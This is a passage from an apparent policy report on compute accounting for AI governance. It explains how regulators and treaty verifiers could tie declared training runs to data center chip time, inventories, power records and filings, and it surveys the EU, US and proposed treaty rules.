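Most of the uncertainty comes from the 40% utilization figure. If the declared run achieved 45%, it needed only 57% of the chip time, which frees another 7% for something else. The table repeats the calculation for other values, on the assumption that a hidden run would achieve the same utilization as the declared one.

| True utilization | Chip time the declared run needed | Unexplained | Possible hidden training |
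|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 67.7% | 2.3% | 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 64.3% | 5.7% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 45% | 57.2% | 12.8% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 51.4% | 18.6% | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The balance excludes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP only if utilization was below about 38.6%, so an error of 1.4 percentage points changes the answer. Errors in the other direction are easier to notice, because at 35% the declared uses would add up to an impossible 103.5% of capacity.

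A log of which chips worked on the run might show that 64,300 chips worked on it for all 90 days, but the verifier still needs to know whether the run needed that many. Baker and colleagues cite utilization figures from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They say there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing, even with physical measurements, and outline three workarounds.

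The simplest is to assume that the operator worked efficiently. The verifier counts the active chip-hours and credits the declared run with

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization),

using a utilization near the best that similar runs have achieved. This leaves the operator little room to gain hidden chip time by being more efficient than the verifier expected. The cost falls on honest operators. If the verifier assumes 50%, an honest site that ran at 40% has 18.6% of its chip time unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save on electricity.

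Alternatively, the verifier can estimate the number of operations from power draw and compare it with the declared number. The energy per operation varies, so one power reading may fit several amounts of work. Repeating the declared work narrows the range. Kimpson and colleagues cut their limit on hidden work by roughly another four-fifths by assuming that hidden work would use as much energy per operation as some real AI calculations they had measured. They call this a conditional case study because it doesn't establish the least energy that useful hidden work could use.

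The third option is to count only the chip-hours in which power draw or network traffic follows the pattern expected of a verified job. This works well alongside the first option, because a software change that raises utilization above the assumed level may also alter the pattern. Researchers still need to find out how easily an operator could imitate the pattern while using less chip time.

### Measuring utilization directly

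A verifier could also repeat a sample of the declared work on the same type of chip and time it. It would need to control some of those chips and run them at a realistic scale, since much of the lost time in a large run comes from chips waiting for other chips.

Cankaya proposes getting more information from exact recomputation. To reproduce a result bit for bit, the verifier has to work out how the software divided up the calculation, including how many requests or examples it processed at once. With those details, it could simulate how busy the processors and memory should have been, then compare the simulation with what the site produced. According to Cankaya, other researchers are working on this but haven't published yet.

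Chips also have counters that show how busy they are. Scher and Thiergart estimate that within a year, a verifier could start using these readings to classify work. They also think an operator could probably defeat this by using about 20% more compute, which a government might readily accept.

Checking more records wouldn't reduce this error, because even completely accurate records of what the chips calculated may not show how much time the calculation needed. A few thousand random checks can show that false records probably cover less than 0.1% of capacity, but the difference between 40% and 45% utilization affects 7% of capacity.

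### Repeated work, spare memory and failed jobs

Honest operators will have gaps in their balances too. One cause is recalculating intermediate results to save memory, which can add a third to the operations counted in the proof. The chips would then do about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the proved 2 × 10²⁶. A verifier who estimated operations from power draw would find 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, more than six times the EU's threshold. Scher and Thiergart give an example with a proportionally larger gap, in which a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice.

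The verifier could forbid repeated operations, but Baker and colleagues say this would make training much less efficient. A milder rule would cap the ratio of operations performed to operations counted in the proof. The two sides also have to use the same definition of utilization. If the chips perform a third more operations than the proof counts, a run with 40% utilization based on counted operations has 53% utilization based on all operations performed. Dividing the proved FLOP by 53% instead of 40% would reduce the run's estimated share of the site's chip time from 64% to 48%, leaving an honest operator to explain another 16% of the site's chip time.

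Accounting for memory can provide a second check, because a hidden job has to store its weights somewhere. If the declared run fills 60 of the 80 gigabytes on each of its 64,300 chips, the remaining 1.3 petabytes could hold more than 60 copies of the full training state of a model like Kimi K3. But honest operators also leave memory free, for example because a model doesn't divide evenly among the chips, so spare memory alone is weak evidence of a hidden job. It would be odder if the run also repeated many operations, since repeating them is meant to save memory.

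Failed jobs can matter just as much. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the run in the example would have about 2,800 interruptions. If each one stopped the whole run for three minutes, they would use up 5.8 days, or 4.1% of the site's chip time. That alone is more than the 3.2% that the verifier can leave unexplained.

An average utilization for the whole 90 days already includes this lost time, but an average measured only while the run was working doesn't. In the second case, the balance needs a separate entry for failures, which the verifier can compare with crash logs and power records. If the lost time were counted in both figures, the operator could use 4.1% of its chip time without accounting for it.

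### How close this is to use

Published estimates of readiness vary a lot:

- The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in 2025 that verifiers could check the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, "today or in the near future".
- Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and give it less than a year of development. However, it depends on repeating samples of declared work, for which they estimate one to five years.
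- Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states can't verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.
- Baker and colleagues list the modeling of utilization among the open research problems. They expect a prover to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

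The UN board may well be right about a rough split between training and inference at a cooperative site. Getting the remainder below 3.2% at a rival government's data center is much harder, and the more cautious estimates seem more accurate for that case.

### Chips that arrive, leave or change jobs

The example assumed that the same 100,000 chips were there for all 90 days. In practice, each balance needs an opening and a closing inventory:

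closing inventory = opening inventory + arrivals − departures.

The capacity calculation then counts each chip only for the days it was at the site. If 8,000 chips arrive on day 45 and nobody records them until the next inventory, the calculation misses 360,000 chip-days. That is enough for 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization, so this mistake alone could hide a training run above the EU's threshold. If the new chips were twice as fast as the old ones, it could hide twice as much compute.

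Routine repairs matter far less. A US supercomputing center recorded a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, the site would replace about 110 chips in 90 days. Even if each one spent a week out of service, the site would lose less than 0.01% of its capacity over that period.

When a chip moves between sites, the inventories should record the date it left one site and the date it arrived at the other. If 5,000 chips spend ten days between sites, neither site's balance includes those 50,000 chip-days, which are enough for 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips can't compute without power, so the verifier could seal the shipment or check that the chips were in storage. A chip register that recorded every move would make such gaps easier to find.

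Some sites will also change how they use their chips. Suppose 25,000 of the chips do only inference and have limits on their network links. The verifier doesn't need to know their utilization, because the limits keep them out of large training runs. If the operator removes the limits on day 60 to use the chips for training, the verifier needs a full account of their use from that day on. Getting the date wrong by a week would misplace 175,000 chip-days, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is probably safest to close the balance on the day of the change, with an inspector present, and open a new one.

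Baker and colleagues based their framework on the IAEA's, which checks whether a country's declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. If the proved run is genuine, the declaration is correct, but the unexplained 5.7% means it may still be incomplete.

When the IAEA's findings at a nuclear facility are ambiguous, one common response is to retake the physical inventory, which the agency describes as time-consuming and costly. A verifier could likewise recount a data center's chips, but this would correct only the capacity side of the balance. Compute accounting depends much more on records made at the time of use, because inspectors can reweigh nuclear material that is still there but can't go back and measure what a chip was doing last month.

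### Small remainders over several periods

A site could pass every 90-day check and still leave enough compute unexplained for a large training run. If it left 3.1% unexplained each time, just under the limit, that would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP per period, or about 3.9 × 10²⁵ over four periods. Developers can save a model's weights and resume training later, so all of this compute could go into one model.

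To exclude a run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over four periods, the verifier would need an average remainder below 0.8%, or below 0.4% if the run were spread over eight. A rolling total, in which each new balance also covers the previous year, would work better than starting from zero every January, because a run could otherwise be split between two years' totals.

A long record also helps the verifier meet such low limits despite the errors in utilization, because random errors partly cancel out while regular hidden work keeps adding up. Suppose each balance is typically off by 2% of one period's capacity in either direction, and the errors are independent. The total is then typically off by 2% × √4 = 4% after four periods and 8% after 16. Hidden work that takes 2% of capacity every period adds up to 8% after four periods and 32% after 16, when it should be obvious.

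Relying on this has two problems. First, it is slow. After four periods the evidence is still fairly weak, and by then the site could have done 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden training. Second, some errors aren't random. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization and the true figure is always 41%, the same error recurs in every balance and adds up just as hidden work would. The verifier should therefore measure utilization again for each major run.

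A prover could also combine small amounts of compute from declared and undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest building in a margin, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. In the 90-day example, the verifier would then look for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the declared site, and the permitted remainder would fall from 3.2% to 1.6%.

### How long to keep records

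A rolling total needs records that cover at least its whole window. Some data may need to be kept longer, since a developer might train on a customer's conversation months after it took place.

At the prices Baker and colleagues used, storing customer data for a month costs about 0.02% as much as processing it with a 70-billion-parameter model, and storing it for a year costs about 0.2% as much. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the data may include medical records or government secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep any data.

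Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk:

- The operator could delete data after a few days if the verifier finds no discrepancy.
- Large customers could keep their own data and produce it on request.
- The verifier could pick a random sample from the hashes, and the operator would store only the data behind those.
- Small customers could vouch for their own data without storing it.

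The last option weakens the balance. If small customers account for a tenth of the site's inference, the verifier can rely only on what those customers report for 2.5% of the site's chip time. The customers might not notice if the operator served them a smaller model than it declared, which would free some of that time for other work.

Deleting data early also limits how long the verifier can wait to draw its sample. If the operator keeps customer data for 30 days, the verifier has to sample at least every 30 days, even though the balance covers 90 days. Once the data is deleted, only the hashes remain, and nobody can repeat the computation.

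A reasonable compromise would be to keep some records longer than others. Inventories, chip-day totals and hashes reveal little, so an operator could keep them for years. It could delete customer data quickly, apart from the sample. Training transcripts fall in between. Developers have their own reasons to keep training data, such as finding bugs and starting new runs, and a verifier might want to re-examine old training code once it has better tools. Baker and colleagues think the prospect of a later examination could deter violations that take a long time.

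### One run at several data centers

A large run may need more chips than one data center holds. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that developers will be able to spread large runs over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verifiers would have to check small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart share this concern about sites with as few as 5,000 chips. At 40% utilization, 5,000 chips can do 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so one such site alone could exceed the EU's threshold.

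When a run uses several sites, each balance needs its own share of the total. The natural rule is to credit every operation to the site whose chips performed it. Suppose a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses three sites:

1.2 × 10²⁶ + 0.6 × 10²⁶ + 0.2 × 10²⁶ = 2 × 10²⁶.

The sites' shares have to add up to the proved total of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each site claims 10% too much, the shares add up to 2.2 × 10²⁶, and the extra 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers chip time that the run never used. This is a milder form of showing the same proof to two inspectors. If the shares add up to only 1.8 × 10²⁶, some of the run happened on chips that aren't in any of the three balances. Doing the missing 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would take about 6,400 chips, so the verifier would have reason to look for a fourth site.

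An inspector cannot make this comparison from one site's records alone. Each site's balance would have to identify the run, for instance by the hash of its transcript, and someone would have to collect the shares. Signed certificates from the chips would make the shares easier to check. If one site fails and another redoes its steps, both have used chip time, but the steps count only once toward the run. The failed site should enter its lost time under failures.

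Spreading a run across sites also tends to lower utilization, because chips at one site have to wait for results from the others. If the middle site's utilization falls from 40% to 30%, its share of 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.3 million chip-days instead of 1.7 million. The extra chip-days are enough for another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, so the verifier has to establish that the chips were in fact waiting. Power readings could help show this.

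If the verifier has network taps at both ends of the links between sites, it can check that the data leaving one site matches the data arriving at the other, and compare the volume with the transcript. For example, if the sites exchange one terabyte per update and the transcript lists 10,000 updates, the taps should record about 10 petabytes. A much larger volume might include results from other work. Any link without a tap could connect the run to an undeclared site, and the balances at the declared sites might still look normal.

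*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes making those links the main point of control. As in the network-tap designs, a verifier's device would record commitments to all traffic. The prover would then have to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs could predict randomly chosen outputs. Better predictions would leave less room in the outputs for the results of hidden work. This limits unexplained information instead of unexplained compute, so it may be a better choice where the verifier can't measure utilization well enough to account for all the compute. It wouldn't show how large the declared run was, which a regulator with a compute threshold still needs to know.

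Rented chips also complicate the accounting, because one customer can use several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor uses a cloud company's allocation logs, bills and usage data to add up the FLOP it supplied to each customer. They describe the method as novel and rate its effectiveness for export control as medium. As of July 2026, US export rules didn't directly regulate cloud access, so the audits would mainly support future limits.

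Such an audit covers only one company's chips. If a customer rents 2,500 chips from each of four companies for 90 days, each company supplies about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but the customer's total is 3.1 × 10²⁵. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that cloud companies share information about large customers, much as banks do to detect fraud.

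## What a legal requirement would contain

Most of the evidence that compute accounting needs, including cloud companies' records about their customers, is unlikely to be shared unless a law requires it. The law would have to specify who reports, which sites and training runs it covers, what each filing contains, and the penalty for a false filing. None of the current rules compared below requires evidence that ties a training run to a data center, although a revoked US order came fairly close to requiring it.

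### Who reports, and about which sites

The evidence is spread across different companies. The developer has the training transcript and knows what the run was for. The cloud provider knows which chips it rented out and for how long. The building may belong to a third company, which has the electricity bills and controls who comes in.

In one workable arrangement, the chip operator would report on each facility and the developer would report on each large training run. Both reports would include the hash of the training transcript, so a regulator could match them. If the developer rents its chips, it could not file a false report without deceiving a second company or getting its cooperation. If the developer owns the chips, as in the two-site example, matching would still expose a run claimed in full at both sites, but not false reports that agree with each other. The building's owner would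 only have to supply power records and let inspectors in.

*Governing Through the Cloud* would also apply a provider's duties to developers that run their own data centers, so that a company couldn't escape them by calling the work internal. It compares providers to banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to prevent money laundering.

A law should set the minimum size of the sites it covers according to the size of the training runs it is meant to cover. At 40% utilization, about 3,200 chips as fast as the H100 can do 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and 32,000 can do 10²⁶. The cutoff has to be lower than these figures because a developer could also use a smaller site for longer, or several sites at once. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so 1,000 is a reasonable starting point for a domestic law, provided that each operator also adds up the chips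 at its smaller sites.

A treaty might cover much smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. That cutoff suits a treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but in a law with the EU's threshold it would burden many small labs for little benefit.

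### A sample filing

The table shows what the two-site company might file for its northern site. The site has 50,000 chips and spent 60 of the 90 days on one training run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filer | Developer and operator of the chips |
| Facility | Northern site, buildings A and B, with address |
| Period | January 1 to March 31, 2027 |
| Chips | 50,000 at the start and end, 55 replaced; hash of the full inventory |
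| Training run | Hash of the transcript; January 5 to March 5; all 50,000 chips |
| Compute proved at this site | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the counting rule and measured utilization (40%) |
| Share of the run done elsewhere | None |
| Chip-days used for training | 3 million |
| Chip-days used for inference | 1.26 million |
| Idle chip-days | 0.18 million |
| Unexplained chip-days | 0.06 million, enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training |
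| Changes of use | To training on January 5, to inference on March 6; notice given 14 days before each |
| Evidence | Recomputation results, chip or network records, power readings, auditor's name |
| Signature | A named senior officer |

The chip-days add up to the site's full 4.5 million, and the unexplained chip-days are too few for a training run above the EU's threshold. If the southern site filed the same transcript hash with the same 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator would immediately see that one of the two filings was wrong.

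The draft by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to submit a first register of their chips, with locations, types, serial numbers and network links, and requires an update at least every 90 days. A quarterly filing would also suit a domestic law. The hashes should reach the regulator more often, perhaps daily, because a company that commits to its records only at the end of a quarter has three months to rewrite them.

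The draft also requires 14 days' notice, and approval, before anyone moves AI chips. A similar notice period for changes of use would give an inspector time to visit before a site switched from inference to training. Requiring approval for every repair would be excessive in a domestic law, since the northern site replaces about four chips a week. A log would be enough. The draft's rule that a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction is worth copying, because it prevents an operator from removing chips from the register by declaring them scrap.

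### Audits, secrecy and fines

The EU already has broad powers to inspect models. Under a regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, weights, and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates the model. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reproduces the regulation in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

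These powers apply to evaluating a model, which is different from auditing a data center. If the company trained its model at the northern site and serves it to customers from the southern one, the "infrastructure that hosts the model" is in the south. It is unclear whether the Commission could use the same power to inspect the northern chips. A facility-linked rule would have to explicitly give auditors access to the site where the model was trained, including its inventory, meters and stored records, and let them visit without warning.

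The same regulation has safeguards for secrets. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission considers any contracts the expert had with the provider during at least the previous 12 months. If a company facing a fine asks to see the evidence, unredacted documents normally go only to named outside advisers, who can't pass them on to the company. A regulator could treat chip inventories the same way.

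A facility rule should require operators to keep their inventories and hashes for at least five years, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine. If operators could delete these records after one year, the evidence would often be gone before the Commission acted.

Fines must be large enough to satisfy the deterrence rule used earlier, that the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. Suppose a hidden run is worth €100 million to a company with annual revenue of €20 billion. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €600 million, which would deter the company if the chance of detection were above one in six. A fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

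Late filings and honest mistakes should carry much smaller penalties than false statements. Missing records should count as unexplained compute, so that an operator gains nothing by losing them.

### What existing laws ask for

The EU AI Act's main threshold is in *Article 51*, which presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to show this. Neither article mentions the data center.

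The Act's technical documentation comes closer, because it must include the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Adding the site, the number and type of chips, and the dates would take only a few more lines, and the provider should already have this information.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered clusters as well as models. It required owners to report the location and computing power of large clusters, which Ansari says were those with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. The order came closest to a facility-linked rule, but it didn't require owners to account for everything each cluster did. The cluster threshold was also too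 high to help check compliance with the order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes 100,000 H100s, so neither site in the two-site example would have qualified, although each could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days.

Two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, instead use a compute threshold to decide which developers they cover, then regulate how those developers manage risk. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers' main duties are to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation.

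Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The White House accord of September 2026 also involves auditors, but it is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

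| Rule | Facility evidence in the duties above | What it would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Sites, chips and dates for each run; access to the training site |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Location and capacity of large clusters | An account of each cluster's work; a lower size limit |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None | A compute report for each run and site; power to audit it |
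| Illinois SB 315 | None | Chip inventories and compute records within the audit |
| White House accord | None | The same records in its minimum standards; legal penalties |

The Illinois audits and the White House standards look like the easiest places to start in the United States, because both already involve someone from outside the company. An auditor checking a safety framework could also compare a sample of the developer's compute figures with its chip inventory and power bills. This would fall well short of a full proof, but it would be the first independent check on those figures.

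### Why a domestic regulator needs less proof

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued in August 2026 that domestic enforcement may be possible without any new technology, because the threat of legal action would do much to deter violations. A hidden training run still leaves chip invoices, electricity bills, emails and job schedules, and dozens of employees may know about it. A regulator with subpoena power can demand these records and question the employees under oath.

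The technical evidence can then be fairly modest. It mainly needs to commit the company to specific statements, such as which 50,000 chips it used for a run and when, so that a lie is easy to recognize once other evidence appears. A hash and a signed inventory would do that even if nobody recomputed any of the training.

Almost none of this works between rival states such as the United States and China. A regulator in one country can't subpoena companies or question engineers in the other, and each government could help its own companies cheat. Neither government would trust the other's chips or any signatures those chips produced, so verification has to rely on physical access and jointly checked equipment instead of the courts.

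The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how intrusive that could be. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check the training code against a list of permitted methods. All clusters above the 16-chip limit must be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring, which could include cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning declared work. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses that need further study.

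Monitoring on this scale has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP makes compute accounting ten times as demanding as the EU's threshold does. At the site with 100,000 chips, a run of that size would take 0.32% of the chip time over 90 days. No published method comes close to accounting for chip time that accurately, which helps explain why the draft relies so heavily on inspectors and the off switch.

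In a 2025 report for Oxford University, Harack and colleagues propose a system that would be less disruptive but slower to build. Chips or network devices would commit to all the data in a computation. The prover would later send the data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both governments had built and guarded together. Programs there would check the data against the rules, and neither side could read it. Cankaya would instead keep the data in a closed room at the prover's own site. A neutral center needs less equipment overall because many sites could share it, but a government has to let its secret data leave the site.

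The two reports give fairly similar timelines:

- **Devices outside the chip**, such as network taps: Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy them within several months of focused work, though many questions about cost and scale remain.
- **New security features inside chips**: Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate of two to five years, with less secure versions possible in months. They hope that retrofitting existing chips would then take another one or two years. Harack and colleagues expect several years to pass before new chips make up a meaningful share of the total.

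Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data center computing, while the MIRI draft agreement would take effect within months. They differ mostly in what happens to unverified chips. Under the MIRI draft, those chips are shut down, so the agreement doesn't have to wait for verification technology. A government that wants to keep its data centers running has to wait for that technology or accept weaker evidence.

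### Secrets and site security

A filing linked to a specific data center reveals more than a compute total does. A competitor who saw one data center's quarterly reports would learn when the company started its latest training run, how many chips it used and how efficiently they worked. The reports might also reveal information about customers if the data center serves only a few.

Regulators can limit this by keeping filings confidential and leaving the detailed records on site, with only hashes and totals going to the government. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. That protects weights, code and customer data well, but it protects chip counts and dates less, because the regulator needs to read them.

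A central list of every large AI data center would also help spies and saboteurs. When the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were under the 1991 START I treaty, they put the coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centers built in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed locations while monitoring continued. The proof would then identify a sealed container instead of an address, and would still prevent an operator from passing off one container's record as another's.

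The concern is harder to answer for the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to watch and to strike in a crisis. They think this would deter governments from breaking the agreement, but a government might reasonably decline to join for the same reason.

### Cost and the burden on customers

At $30,000 each, the northern site's chips would cost $1.5 billion. Cankaya's cost ceiling of 10% of the monitored hardware would then be $150 million, and the ideal of 1% would be $15 million. Nobody has shown that a complete system can meet either target.

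The lower target would probably be much harder for small sites to meet. The Institute for Progress puts the price of a current rack-scale AI system at over $3 million, so a closed room of three racks would cost at least $9 million. That is 0.6% of the price of the northern site's chips, but over 9% for a site with 3,200 chips. Older hardware would be cheaper, and small operators could share a room, but they would then have to send their data to it. A law could also let small sites file simpler evidence, as long as it limited how many such sites one company could use.

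Most cloud customers need not notice such a law, because providers can track usage from their billing data. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would equal about 6.9 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. If the first warning came at a tenth of that, a start-up renting eight H100s for a month would use less than 1% of the amount that triggers it.

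The few customers above that level would face a real burden, since they would have to identify their large runs and perhaps keep data for later checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that some customers might move to countries with looser rules, and that foreign governments might avoid American providers. A domestic law can't fully prevent either. It could require domestic developers to report their runs abroad, but auditing a foreign site would need the host country's cooperation.

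### When models need less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, which undermines any fixed threshold. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years.

This is a bigger problem for a facility-linked rule than for an ordinary reporting law, because smaller sites start to matter too. About 120 chips could now do in 90 days what used to take 3,200 chips. At the 100,000-chip site, the unexplained share would have to fall from 3.2% to 0.12%. Scher and colleagues expect investigators could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

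At the same time, the largest training runs keep growing. Ansari cites a doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable but miss more of the capable models trained on less compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators keep updating their thresholds and use other measures alongside compute.

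The AI Act already requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with the technology, and lets it designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as one "with systemic risk" on other grounds. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an urgent case, for up to 30 days, before governments had to agree. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, a far more drastic measure that few governments seem likely to accept soon.

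Domestic law would work better if the duty to keep records did not depend on the reporting threshold. Every site above a certain size would keep inventories and hashes, whatever it was doing. If a surprisingly capable model later appeared, a regulator could trace which chips had trained it, even if the run had been too small to report. The records wouldn't cover sites too small to be on the register, so they will probably become less useful if training efficiency keeps improving at the current rate.

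### Starting with signed declarations

A regulator could begin with signed declarations, which need no new equipment, before a complete proof system is ready. Each company would file the sample form above, signed by a senior officer and without the recomputation results. The regulator could punish missing filings, spot a run claimed twice, and check that each run's shares add up. If a whistleblower later revealed a hidden run, the signed form would make prosecution easier. But declarations alone wouldn't expose a careful, consistent lie, and between rival states they would add little to what intelligence agencies already know.

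The next step would be independent metering, with an outside auditor counting the chips, installing power meters and collecting hashes as the work happened. The regulator could then challenge an operator that reported a site as idle while it drew full power, or that declared inference while the site's power use rose and fell as it does in training. The regulator still couldn't establish a run's size to within a few percent, or recognize most reinforcement learning. Collecting hashes would be useful even before anyone could check them, because auditors could test old records later if the operator had kept the data.

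Full proof would also require recomputing random samples and recording which particular chips did the work. With accurate enough accounting, a regulator could enforce a limit on the size of a run at a declared site and reject a proof of work done elsewhere. The regulator would still know nothing about undeclared sites.

The MIRI draft's appendix describes a similar progression between the United States and China. The two countries would start with joint declarations and research, then confidentially disclose data center locations and capacities each year, and then test verification before agreeing to binding limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could deal with chips at the largest sites first, for example sites with over 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with over 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could find the sites in the same order, but this schedule gives a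 dishonest government more time to hide the rest.

A law should probably tie each step to a test result rather than a date, since estimates of when the technology will be ready vary so much. Ansari, for example, cites 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years for it to spread widely, so a 2029 deadline might be unenforceable. The law could require full proof once a trial on several thousand chips had kept both false alarms and missed runs below a stated rate.

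The Institute for Progress has proposed ways to run such trials. Teams would receive small clusters, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team cheating. Industry and government would also build a pilot data center designed for verification. The institute estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, so a shortage of engineers could delay the later stages as much as legal disputes could.
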